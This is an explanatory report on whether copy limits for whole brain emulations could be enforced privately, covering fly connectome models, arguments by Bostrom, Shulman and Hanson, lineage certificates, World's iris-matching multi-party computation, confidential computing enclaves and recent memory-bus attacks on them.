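# Counting Copies of an Emulated Mind Without Reading Its Thoughts

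## Why copies of a mind might be limited, and what counting them could expose

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Technicians would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model from the scan. If the method worked, the running model would go on thinking, remembering and behaving as that person did. This emulated mind would be a file, so anyone with the file and enough computers could run thousands of copies.

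Several writers expect that societies would want to cap the number of copies of an emulated mind. Enforcing a cap requires an accurate count, but the natural way to tell whether two running programs are the same person is to look inside them, which could expose that person's thoughts. This report is about whether anyone could enforce a cap without doing that. No human emulation exists, so the evidence has to come from cryptography and computer security already in use, and applying it to minds is inference.

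### How far emulation has got

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory trace or report that there is none. This difference matters for privacy because a diary model holds what a person chose to write down, while an emulation would also hold the rest.

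The fruit fly is the best test of progress so far. In 2024 researchers completed a wiring map, or connectome, of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports a map of a male's brain and nerve cord together, with over 166,000 neurons, the largest such map to date.

A Berkeley group, with Philip Shiu as first author, turned the female map into a working model by giving every neuron the same simple rule, under which it accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what the group measured from what it assumed. Only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts come from the map. The researchers took the rest from another model's predictions or set it to one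 value for the whole brain. Even so, when they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. They also tested the model's predictions on live flies by activating the relevant cells with light, and found that some predictions were right and others were wrong.

In March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The simulation largely lacks learning and hormonal changes, and visual input hardly affects what the fly does. Engineers chose by hand how activity in a few neurons should steer the body, and controllers trained to imitate real flies generate the walking movements.

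The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes a test in which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a roundworm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. It learned to do so, which makes a walking body weak evidence of a fly's mind behind it. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that the firm's creation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

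*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) attributes more to the wiring, since the map plus a faithful model of the compound eye was enough for several visual tasks. But versions with freely rewired connections, which ignored the physical distance between neurons, scored higher, so a good score does not show that a copy is faithful either. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, lists what the map leaves out, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, and writes that "we have not uploaded flies".

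The neuron counts in the table come from *Research Report*, a web edition of the 2025 survey. The rest comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, with the male fly added.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | About ten complete maps | Brain and body together reproduce basic behaviours |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Mostly single circuits |
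| Fruit fly | about 140,000 (brain) | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain, with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Cortical circuits with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 104 neurons fully checked | Human-scale runs that test computing capacity |

Even the worm entry slightly overstates the field's progress. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats a leading worm simulation as a model of one kind of behaviour, well short of a complete digital twin. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, though the largest dense map of mouse tissue covers about 0.2% of the brain. A human brain has roughly half a million times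 as many neurons as the male fly map, and Januszewski and Jain say modelling a human brain remains out of reach.

The fly's connectome is free to download, and people soon had it running in Minecraft and tried to make it play Doom. This harms no one, but it gives some idea of how copies of a brain file spread once it is public.

### Reasons for a limit

An *instance* is one running copy of an emulated mind, as opposed to a stored file. A *lineage* is all the instances that descend from the same registered scan. A *copy limit* caps how many instances of a lineage may run at once or in a set period.

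Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively offer the main arguments for limiting copies in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society has to either give up one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. A universal basic income has a similar problem. A budget of *B* that pays each person *s* can support *B/s* people, and while a human population takes decades to double, a lineage of copies could double as fast as its backers could rent machines. Bostrom and Shulman accept that reproduction might strain any safety net in the very long run, but digital copying brings the problem into the short run.

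They also want rules against creating minds whose lives would not be adequately good, because a firm or state that creates minds for profit may have none of a parent's sympathy. They don't think a copy's consent is enough, since an unusually compliant person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass if there were demand for such workers.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) had earlier described a different danger: superorganisms, or groups of related copies that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. To raise productivity, an employer could save a worker's state at peak alertness, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. People who accept deletion would take work from those who object, and competition would fill the economy with them. Because every copy starts from the same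 saved state and none lives long enough to change its mind, a superorganism could staff an army or a police force with officers of identical loyalty. Shulman imagines a war in which retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its losses by adding new hardware.

These arguments do not all require the same count. The safety net depends on how many instances are alive at one time, which a perfect count would track well. Shulman's short-lived workers could stay within a limit of five at once and still number thousands in a week, so a perfect count would help prevent his superorganisms only if the rule capped the copies started over a period. Preventing bad lives depends little on number, since even a lineage with one member can be miserable. A perfect count would help there only by keeping down the number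 of possible victims.

### Reasons against

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) mostly assumes that nobody restricts copying. He expects people to create emulations whenever a job pays somewhat more than the hardware costs, which pushes wages down to near subsistence. He thinks this life tolerable, since a poor emulation need not feel hunger, pain or sickness. Hanson grants that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He also thinks votes could feasibly be weighted by the speed at which a mind runs, but that this would take intrusive monitoring.

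Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, weakens one of the reasons for copy limits, though it doesn't argue against them directly. Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade already provide most of the gains Shulman attributes to self-sacrifice. Emulations can agree to the terms of a life before it begins, including that it will end when they can no longer pay for their hardware. He also argues that keeping values uniform across a large group is expensive, and that relying on one master version would slow innovation, because copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge again. He therefore expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, but not ones on the scale of a civilisation. If he is right, the military case for a limit is much weaker. The voting and safety-net cases still hold, because they depend on the number of copies, whatever those copies value.

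Shulman himself raises what is probably the harder objection. A country that restricts copying gives up growth, and in an economy that doubles every few weeks, a less scrupulous rival could soon overtake it. Other countries might then drop their own limits. Cryptography cannot solve this problem, because a private count helps only where there is a rule to enforce. But a private count is relevant to Hanson's complaint about surveillance, which assumes that anyone checking the number of copies must also see much more.

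### What a direct comparison would expose

Bostrom and Shulman accept that society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can run a mind, including privately owned computers. The simplest way to enforce a copy limit across all that hardware is to let an inspector access every machine, read out the running minds, compare them, and count how many are the same person.

A byte-by-byte comparison would fail almost at once, because two instances begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences. An hour after copying, no two files would match. The inspector would have to look for what the instances still share, which is everything from before the copying, including the person's most private memories, such as things they have told nobody. This would also expose other people's secrets, such as a friend's confession.

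Even if nobody knows how to read a memory out of a brain model, someone who holds the complete state can start it and ask. Shulman describes how an operator could learn copies' loyalties by putting them through staged situations and monitoring the emulation software directly. He proposes this for creating a trusted workforce, but it would work just as well for an interrogator. Hanson lists exposed secrets, torture and slavery among the things emulations would fear from mind theft. An inspection regime that collects minds in order to compare them would therefore store exactly the files a thief would want, and a single command could start any of them as an unlicensed instance.

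To get round this, Bostrom and Shulman propose that the inspector could itself be a digital mind with full access, which reports whether it found a crime and then deletes its memory of the visit. Its source code could be public, so that all parties could check how it works. Hanson has a similar idea, in which short-lived police copies study private information and report only violations. This is better than a human official who takes notes. But the inspector still reads everything, so the person inspected loses *mental privacy*, which is control over access to their thoughts, memories and feelings, even if the inspector later forgets what it read. They also have to trust that the inspector really does forget, and that nobody copied it beforehand.

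### From the 1993 post to Christiano

The worry is older than any of these proposals. On 1 June 1993 Steve Witham posted *Verifying Privacy as an Upload/AI?* to two internet mailing lists, one for the cypherpunks, who promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy, and one for the extropians, who were enthusiasts for radical technology. Witham (1993) asked whether a process running in a computer could ever verify that it had privacy, and how a person about to be uploaded could arrange to keep it. He also asked whether one could stop "the bad guys" from copying a person and torturing information out of the copy, or be secure even if they succeeded. He found the problem tough even assuming strong public-key cryptography, truly tamper-proof computers, and operating systems with proven barriers between programs.

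*Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) took up much the same fear 28 years later and sketched an answer. Christiano wanted digital people to control their surroundings and to be safe from unauthorised duplication and rewinding, even by an adversary who has their source code. Witham had assumed trustworthy hardware, but Christiano proposed using cryptography to modify the person's own code. He said this would take a great deal of computation with the cryptography of the day, and expected that most digital people would probably never use it.

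Both men were concerned with people who are copied against their will. Under a copy limit, however, the emulated person may want the extra copy herself, her employer may want it even more, and the party who needs assurance is an outsider with no right to look at her mind. Protection against theft does not let that outsider learn how many copies exist. None of these writers, from Witham to Christiano, supplies a complete scheme for counting copies privately, though someone else may have published one. The parts that such a scheme would need come from ordinary cryptography, which people developed for other purposes.

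### Ada, and five tools

Suppose Ada, an emulated person, is licensed to run 5 instances at once. Three *hosts*, the operators of the computers she runs on, have two, two and one of them. Every hour a *registry*, the body that enrols lineages and checks their counts, wants to know whether the total is still 5 or fewer. It has no good reason to know what Ada thinks, and perhaps none to know how she divides her instances among the hosts.

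A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit gives a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A hash can therefore identify the stored scan that Ada registered, but not her running instances, because their contents constantly change.

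A *digital signature* is a string that only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the registry signs Ada's licence, a host can verify that the licence is genuine and that nobody has changed the 5 to a 50. A signature shows who vouched for a statement but does not prove that the statement is true.

A *commitment* fixes a value now and keeps it hidden until the owner reveals it. One simple form is *c* = *H*(*n*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function, *n* is the hidden number and *r* is a long random string. A host could publish *c* to commit itself to "two instances" and would be unable to change the figure later. The random string is essential because without it anyone could hash the numbers from 0 to 5 and see which one matched.

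*Attestation* is a signed statement by a chip about which program it has loaded. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, so a remote registry can check that a host started the approved software unaltered. The registry has to trust the manufacturer and the chip, and a statement about one chip doesn't show what runs on another.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ada's hosts could commit to their counts *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ and jointly prove that *n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃ ≤ 5 without revealing the total or the individual counts to the registry. The proof covers only the committed numbers, so a host that runs three of Ada's instances but commits to two would still pass, and an instance on a machine unknown to the registry would be left out of the sum.

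## Defining a copy and registering a mind

Checking that Ada stays within her limit of five instances requires a definition of one instance. Human bodies are rarely hard to count, but an operator can pause an emulated person, run her at a thousand times human speed, or start her for ten minutes and then delete her. A carelessly written limit would lead to miscounts in all of these cases.

### What the limit should count

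A sensible limit would probably exclude stored files. A file on a disk has no experiences and does not vote, and counting backups would penalize Ada for keeping the files she needs to survive a hardware failure. The backups would still need guarding, since Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

Bostrom and Shulman distinguish the number of running copies from how long each copy's experience lasts, quantities that a human census can lump together. They calculate the length of experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of the computation. At 1,000 times human speed, one hour on the clock holds 1,000 subjective hours, or about 42 days. Ada's five instances could then live through a combined total of nearly seven months between one check and the next. A count of simultaneous instances would still give five, and so would a count of *instance-hours*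 (one instance running for one hour). Five is the right answer if the limit exists to protect voting. If it exists to stop one lineage from flooding the labour market, the law would have to cap subjective hours, and the registry would have to learn how fast each instance runs, which Ada may prefer to keep private.

If a processor time-shares between ten instances, switching so quickly that each one advances for a tenth of the time, a count taken at a single moment would include only one of them. Counting every instance that advances at any point in the hour would fix this, with any instance that stays frozen throughout treated as a stored file. But a host could still run five instances in the even hours and another five in the odd hours, so each hourly count would include only five. This is probably harmless for a labour market, since ten half-time workers do the work of five, but it doubles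 the number of voters.

If Shulman's disposable workers lasted ten minutes each, five slots would be enough for 720 of them a day. Counting every instance that advances during the hour would catch them, but it would also count an instance twice if it crashed and restarted from a backup within that hour. From outside, a crash and a restart look like a deletion and a fresh start. The least bad rule is probably to let a restarted instance inherit the crashed one's slot, and to cap the number of restarts per day.

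The hardest case is a copy that has lived apart for years. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that survival depends on psychological connectedness (direct links, such as a memory of yesterday) and continuity (overlapping chains of such links). Connectedness fades over decades, while continuity can last a lifetime. Neither idea settles the status of two copies of one ancestor, because each copy is linked to the ancestor but not to the other copy. Bostrom and Shulman note that related instances may be closer to each other than a human is to his own distant past, and suggest that they could share rights and responsibilities. This closeness is a good reason to treat recent copies as one lineage, but a much weaker one for copies that parted 20 years ago.

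A legislature might therefore let a copy leave the lineage after ten subjective years apart. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that point in less than four days. If each departing copy then received a licence for five instances of its own, Ada's five would become 25 in four days and nearly two million within a month. Letting copies leave is safe only if each one takes its slot with it, so that Ada's licence drops to four instances and the new person's starts at one.

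Suppose Ada's licence uses a simple rule. It counts every instance of her lineage that advances at any time in the hour, at any speed, and an instance restarted after a crash keeps its slot.

### Five tests and four possible cheats

A scheme for enforcing the licence would have to pass these tests:

- **No undercounting.** If six instances run, the registry finds out.
- **No false accusation.** If five run, nobody reports six, and nobody mistakes a stranger for Ada.
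- **No access to mental content**, even for the people who carry out the check.
- **Little metadata.** The registry learns as little as possible about where, when and how fast Ada runs.
- **Survival.** A power cut or a broken network link must not end Ada's life because a check is overdue.

The host has the most obvious motive to cheat, because it sells Ada's labour, and it controls the machine, the network and the clock. Ada may also want a sixth instance, and if she and the host work together, no insider will report it. The registry could inflate a dissident's count, overlook a friend's extra instance, or use the checks to track people. A thief with a stolen backup has no reason to contact the registry, so a scheme that relies on reports from hosts will miss him unless someone also searches for unregistered machines.

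### Certificates that pass from parent to copy

The easiest way to establish that two instances are the same person is to keep records of descent. When Ada enrols, the registry signs a certificate containing her lineage number, the lineage's limit, and a public key. Only her first instance holds the matching private key. When that instance makes a copy, the copy generates its own key pair, and the parent signs a certificate for it with the lineage number and the time of copying. To check a grandchild, a host verifies three signatures: the registry's on Ada's first certificate, Ada's on the child's, and the child's on the grandchild's.

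Defining copies by lineage means that nobody has to read a mind's memories to identify one, and that two minds can't be mistaken for copies just because they are similar. A copy that has changed beyond recognition still belongs to the lineage until the law lets it leave.

A product loosely similar to this arrangement is already on sale. World, an identity project that Sam Altman co-founded, lets people prove online that they are human. The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026) describes a World product that lets a person delegate such proofs to an AI agent, which then presents them to other services. Here too, a credential passes from a registered person to software, although the agent is not a copy of its owner.

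Certificates leak some metadata, because together they form a family tree with dates. They also work only if each secret key stays in one place. If the key is stored in the instance's ordinary memory, copying the memory copies the key, and two instances can present the same certificate. Preventing this requires special hardware.

There is a more fundamental gap at enrolment, where the chain starts. If Ada enrols her scan twice under different names, she gets two lineages with five instances each, and every certificate in both is valid. The registry therefore has to check at enrolment whether it has already registered this mind. That requires comparing minds, which the certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

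### Why a hash cannot recognise Ada

The registry could keep a hash of every enrolled scan and refuse duplicates, but this would stop only someone who submits exactly the same file, because changing one bit gives an unrelated hash. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in the usual text encoding, but their hashes under SHA-256, a standard hash function, begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. If Ada lets her scan run for one second before submitting it, its hash changes.

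Biometric engineers have the same difficulty, since two photographs of one eye never match exactly. *Biometric security at any scale*, a page by Inversed Tech, one of World's contractors, lists the methods the firm considered, including locality-sensitive hashing, which gives similar inputs similar or identical outputs, and fuzzy commitments, which tolerate a few wrong bits. If minds were registered with a hash that preserves closeness, anyone who obtained the list could hash guesses about a person and see which ones come close. World instead uses *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers jointly calculate a result from data that none of them can read.

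### Comparing records that nobody can read

The method begins by splitting each number into random-looking shares. To split 7 between three computers, working modulo 100, one can pick 31 and 90 at random and then choose 86, because the three shares add up to 207, which reduces to 7. No single share reveals anything about the original number. If the computers hold shares of two numbers, each can add its own two shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying is harder, because the computers have to exchange randomised messages.

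Addition and multiplication are enough to measure how far apart two strings of bits are. The *Hamming distance* is the number of positions at which they differ, and for strings *a* and *b* it equals

Σ*a*ᵢ + Σ*b*ᵢ − 2Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

For 1011 and 1001 this gives 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is correct because they differ only in the third position. The first two sums need no communication. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique that computes the sum of products with no more communication than a single multiplication needs, however long the strings are. For a database of a million records, this cuts the traffic from about 3 GB to 2 MB. The computers then jointly test whether each distance falls below a threshold and merge the answers into a single bit that indicates whether any record matched. The process does not reveal to them the distances or which record matched.

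### World's iris check

World uses this protocol to stop people from enrolling twice. A device called the Orb photographs both eyes and turns each iris into a 12,800-bit code, with a mask marking the parts hidden by eyelashes. It splits the codes into shares and sends them to three parties. Because people tilt their heads, the parties try 31 rotations of each eye, which makes 62 code comparisons for each stored record. They also compare newcomers in the same batch with one another. With eight high-end graphics processors per party, Bloemen and colleagues matched a batch of 32 people against 4.2 million stored codes in just under two seconds, a rate of 4.29 billion code comparisons a second.

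The privacy guarantee assumes that all three parties follow the protocol and that no two pool their shares, since any two could together reconstruct every code. Bloemen and colleagues say the protocol can be strengthened against parties who deviate from it. Least Authority's *World* (2024) records an outside security review of the three-party version, completed that November.

World launched a revised system in 2025. The blockchain firm Nethermind and three universities (Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea, and Berkeley) operate it, and neither of World's own organisations runs a node, according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) gives a speed of up to 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons" a second. If this counts pairs of people, at 62 code comparisons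 each, it is close to the earlier figure of 4.29 billion, which comes to about 69 million pairs. In October 2026 World said it had verified more than 18 million people, The Block reported.

Even a perfect comparison can let someone in twice. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *BioBind*, describe three ways:

- Someone opens two enrolment sessions at once. Neither has stored a record yet, so both checks correctly come back as unique.
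- Someone submits a genuine code for the check and an encrypted string of zeros for storage, which leaves no trace for the next check to find.
- The operator of the database throws the new record away and reports that it has stored it.

They propose tying the check, the stored record and the credential to one capture, confirming every addition, and discarding a verdict if the database has changed since. Wang and colleagues could not establish from the sources they inspected that World's published protocol verifies additions or discards outdated verdicts, but they stress that they did not audit the live system. All three tricks should also work when registering minds. For example, Ada could apply at two offices in the same minute, or a corrupt registry could lose a friend's record.

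World's critics have mostly been regulators. El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026) reports that World suspended its return to Spain after four days because the data protection agency warned of possible violations. The same article reports that in December 2024 the Bavarian authority ordered World to delete iris codes collected without adequate safeguards. In January 2026 Kenya's data protection office confirmed that World's developer had deleted all the biometric data it had taken from Kenyans, according to Capital FM's *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026). Biometric Update's *World’s iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another* gives the regulator's reasons: the company had skipped a required impact assessment, and paying people in cryptocurrency undermined their free consent.

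Colombia's regulator went furthest in addressing the cryptography. World's companies argued that encrypted codes, split up and spread over several systems, were no longer personal data, according to ENTER.CO's *SIC confirma el cierre de World Foundation en Colombia*. The regulator rejected this because the system as a whole could still identify the person. That seems right, and the same would be true of Ada, because secret sharing keeps the registry from reading her record, but the record is useless unless the registry can recognise her.

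Deletion is a problem for a copy limit because a person whose record is gone can enrol again as someone new. If Ada could demand deletion whenever she liked, she could get a new licence each time. The registry would have to refuse her requests while any of her instances was running. It couldn't rely on her consent to keep her record, because enrolment under a copy limit would be compulsory.

### Missed duplicates and false matches

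A matcher can miss a real duplicate, which leads to undercounting, or match two different people, which leads to a false accusation. The *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD*, a set of published test results for World's open-source iris software, uses public images from 2005, which are weak evidence of the error rate among 18 million people in the field.

The best independent figures are old. In 2013 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that some matchers missed fewer than 1.5% of duplicates when they searched 1.6 million people with one eye, and half as many with both. In a 2018 NIST evaluation, the best matcher missed about 1 in 150 with 160,000 people enrolled, while wrongly flagging 1 newcomer in 1,000. At that miss rate, someone who made about 100 attempts to register a second time would have an even chance of succeeding if the attempts were independent. They would not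 be fully independent in practice, but a registry would still need to limit them. People already have a reason to try this at World, where verification unlocks recurring claims to its cryptocurrency, according to Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* (2026), and Ada would have one too, since a second licence would give her five more workers.

False matches grow much faster than the population. Among *N* people there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a million enrolments make about 500 billion pairs. At a false-match rate of one in a billion, about 500 of those pairs will match by accident. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, Daugman compares this to the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include a shared birthday. He derives a critical population of roughly √(1.386/*f*) for a false-match rate *f*, above which at least one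 false match is more likely than not. The table gives his figures, with the expected number of false matches calculated for two populations.

| False-match rate per pair | Population at which a false match is likelier than not | Expected among 1 million | Expected among 18 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1,177 | 500,000 | 162 million |
| 1 in a billion | 37,229 | 500 | 162,000 |
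| 1 in a trillion | 1.2 million | 0.5 | 162 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 37 million | 0.0005 | 0.16 |

A single iris gives a false match rate of about one in a billion if the matcher lets 30% of the bits disagree. Irises allow such low rates because their patterns are so random that even identical twins have different ones. Daugman calculates that if both eyes must match, with at most 29% of the bits disagreeing in each, the rate falls to around 1 in 10²⁰, low enough for 12 billion people. World seems to use the second eye to catch more duplicates instead, since Bloemen and colleagues describe it as protection against missed ones. Accepting a match in either eye catches more cheats but raises about twice as many false alarms, while requiring both eyes to match nearly eliminates false alarms but makes evasion easier.

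The registry would need a feature of minds that, like the iris, differs at random between people and stays the same while a person learns. Nobody knows whether such a feature exists, and there are no two human emulations on which to test a candidate. Somebody would also have to invent a short code for brains, because even one bit per neuron would make a record 6.7 million times as long as an iris code. The registry couldn't compare such records position by position, as it can with iris codes, because the neurons of two brains don't correspond one to one.

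The software that computes such a code would also have to read the whole scan unencrypted. Wang and colleagues accept this for faces, and rely on a certified enrolment station that erases the original after use. Private matching protects Ada only once the code exists, so the code would have to be extracted inside hardware that nobody can look into. The 500 false matches could affect up to 1,000 innocent people, and appeals would be difficult because an official usually settles them by comparing the two records by eye, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

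### Laundering an edited copy

A host who wants a sixth Ada might change her slightly and enrol her as a new person. Shulman lists edits an operator could make to an emulation, such as imitating the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and expects most of them to leave it impaired or mentally ill. This gives the registry some protection, because an impaired Ada is worth less. But some edits, such as renumbering all the neurons, change the file without affecting how the model runs. The matching software would have to identify copies despite any such edit.

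Wang and colleagues found that volunteers who changed their appearance evaded the duplicate check for faces in 1.8% of attempts. Those volunteers could alter only how they looked to a camera. A host who can rewrite any part of the file, and who can practise in private if he has the matching software, should do far better, though this is an inference from faces to minds. If the code relies on incidental details of the wiring, he can edit them without much harm to Ada's work. He can't change her memories, skills and temperament much without spoiling the worker he wants, but a code that relies on those would summarise exactly what she wants to keep private.

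The registry could avoid most of this by checking where a file came from. A human emulation starts with a brain scan, and the scanner could sign the file it produces, much as World relies on the Orb to confirm that an eye is live. The registry would enrol a new lineage only with such a signature, which an edited copy would lack. Staff could also run an ordinary iris check while the person is still at the clinic. That would catch most people who come back for a second scan, using existing technology and without comparing minds.

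This means trusting the clinic instead, where a bribed technician could sign an edited copy as a fresh scan. It also doesn't work for preserved brains without usable eyes or for scans that predate the rules. In those cases, the registry would have to rely on similarity matching, which makes errors.

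## Running a mind on hardware its host cannot read

Once Ada has enrolled, her instances run on computers that belong to her hosts. The owner of an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory, so a host could copy Ada's thoughts, her secret keys and her whole file without telling anyone. *Confidential computing* is meant to prevent this by running a program in an *enclave*, a protected environment whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the machine's operator from reading it.

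Intel's SGX protects single programs, and its TDX protects virtual machines, which are complete computers simulated in software. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. NVIDIA has extended the idea to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models, though none of these products was designed for minds.

### Starting one instance

Suppose a host wants to start one of Ada's five instances. It has her mind only as an encrypted file. It also has the emulator, a public program that runs such files and is the same for everyone.

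1. The host loads the emulator into an enclave, and the chip computes a hash of it, called the measurement. Ada's file is not part of the measurement, which therefore reveals nothing about her.
2. The emulator creates a fresh key pair inside the enclave. The chip then signs an attestation containing the measurement, the new public key and a random number from whoever asked for the statement, so that the host can't reuse an old one.
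3. Whoever holds the key to Ada's file checks the signature and the measurement, and sends the file key encrypted with the enclave's public key.
4. The emulator decrypts Ada's file and starts her. The processor encrypts data on its way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back, using keys that the host's operating system never has.
5. To save Ada to disk, the enclave *seals* her state, which means encrypting it with a key that the chip derives from its own secret and the program's identity.

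The registry should not hold the file key, because it could then decrypt Ada whenever it liked. Another of her instances, or a trustee she chose, could hold the key instead.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to seal data in SGX. If the enclave seals Ada to the exact program, only that version of the emulator can open her file, and an update could make the file inaccessible unless the old version transfers her first. If it seals her to the developer's identity, any program from the same developer on that machine can open the file, including one that prints her memories. Either way, the key depends on the chip, so the sealed file can't be opened if the processor burns out. To survive that, Ada needs another encrypted backup whose key is kept elsewhere. Sealing also doesn't prevent cloning or rollback, which need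 separate remedies.

If everything works as designed, the host and the registry learn the following.

| | Host | Registry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | The emulator's public code | The measurement |
| Ada's mind | An encrypted file and its size | Nothing |
| Location | Which of its machines she is on | Possibly which chip, from its certificate |
| Activity | Start and stop times, power use, network traffic | When each attestation took place |

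The attestation contains no count of instances, so the registry can count them only if the approved emulator reports each one it starts. The registry can rely on these reports because the measurement shows that nobody has altered the emulator.

The third step is also less secure than it looks. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a flaw in connections that rely on attestation. An attacker can let the client verify a genuine enclave and then divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Ada's trustee could likewise verify a genuine machine and then send her key to a compromised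 one.

### Spreading one mind over many chips

An emulated human would probably not fit on one chip. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. NVIDIA's B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so Ada would need about 550 of these GPUs for storage alone. This is a rough guess, since nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, but it shows that protecting a single processor would not be enough.

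Multi-chip protection is recent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypted traffic between the main processor and the GPU, but left the GPU's memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. According to the same paper, the next generation, which includes the B200, closed both gaps.

The best measurements of how much this protection slows computation come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same AI workloads on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off. With protection on, running a well-configured language model was 1–3% slower, and training one was 10–13% slower. Poor software settings could increase the slowdown to 30–40%. The calculations themselves take almost no extra time. The slowdown comes from communication, because each instruction sent to a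 GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer and bandwidth between GPUs falls by 10–18%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

Running an emulation would probably be more like training a language model than using one, because distant parts of a brain constantly exchange signals. Even so, a 13% loss would hardly deter a host. Delay could matter more, especially to a host that sells fast labour. Asad and Grunseid found that a short message between two GPUs took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. If the emulator advances Ada in steps of one millisecond of brain time, and each step needs at least one such message, unencrypted links would cap her at about 270 times human speed and encrypted ones at about 69.

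NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it joins 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in one security domain, and confidential computing on its hardware reaches up to 98% of unprotected performance. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform of this kind. One rack would still be several times too small for 100 terabytes, so Ada's parts would have to communicate between racks. Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between machines to be harder to protect efficiently, but they did not measure it.

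Attestation also reveals less about the number of copies when a mind is spread across many chips. If 1,100 chips all attest that they are running the emulator, they could be running one Ada with plenty of spare memory or two Adas side by side. The registry again has to rely on what the emulator reports.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Several research teams have recently broken these protections with cheap devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. The table covers four such attacks. DDR4 is the older type of server memory, and DDR5 is the current type.

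| Attack | Products | Equipment | What fell | Vendors' reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Secrecy, including attestation keys | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Secrecy, and protection against altered memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, including Intel attestation keys | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
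| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Assurance that memory is up to date; on TDX also secrecy and attestation | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

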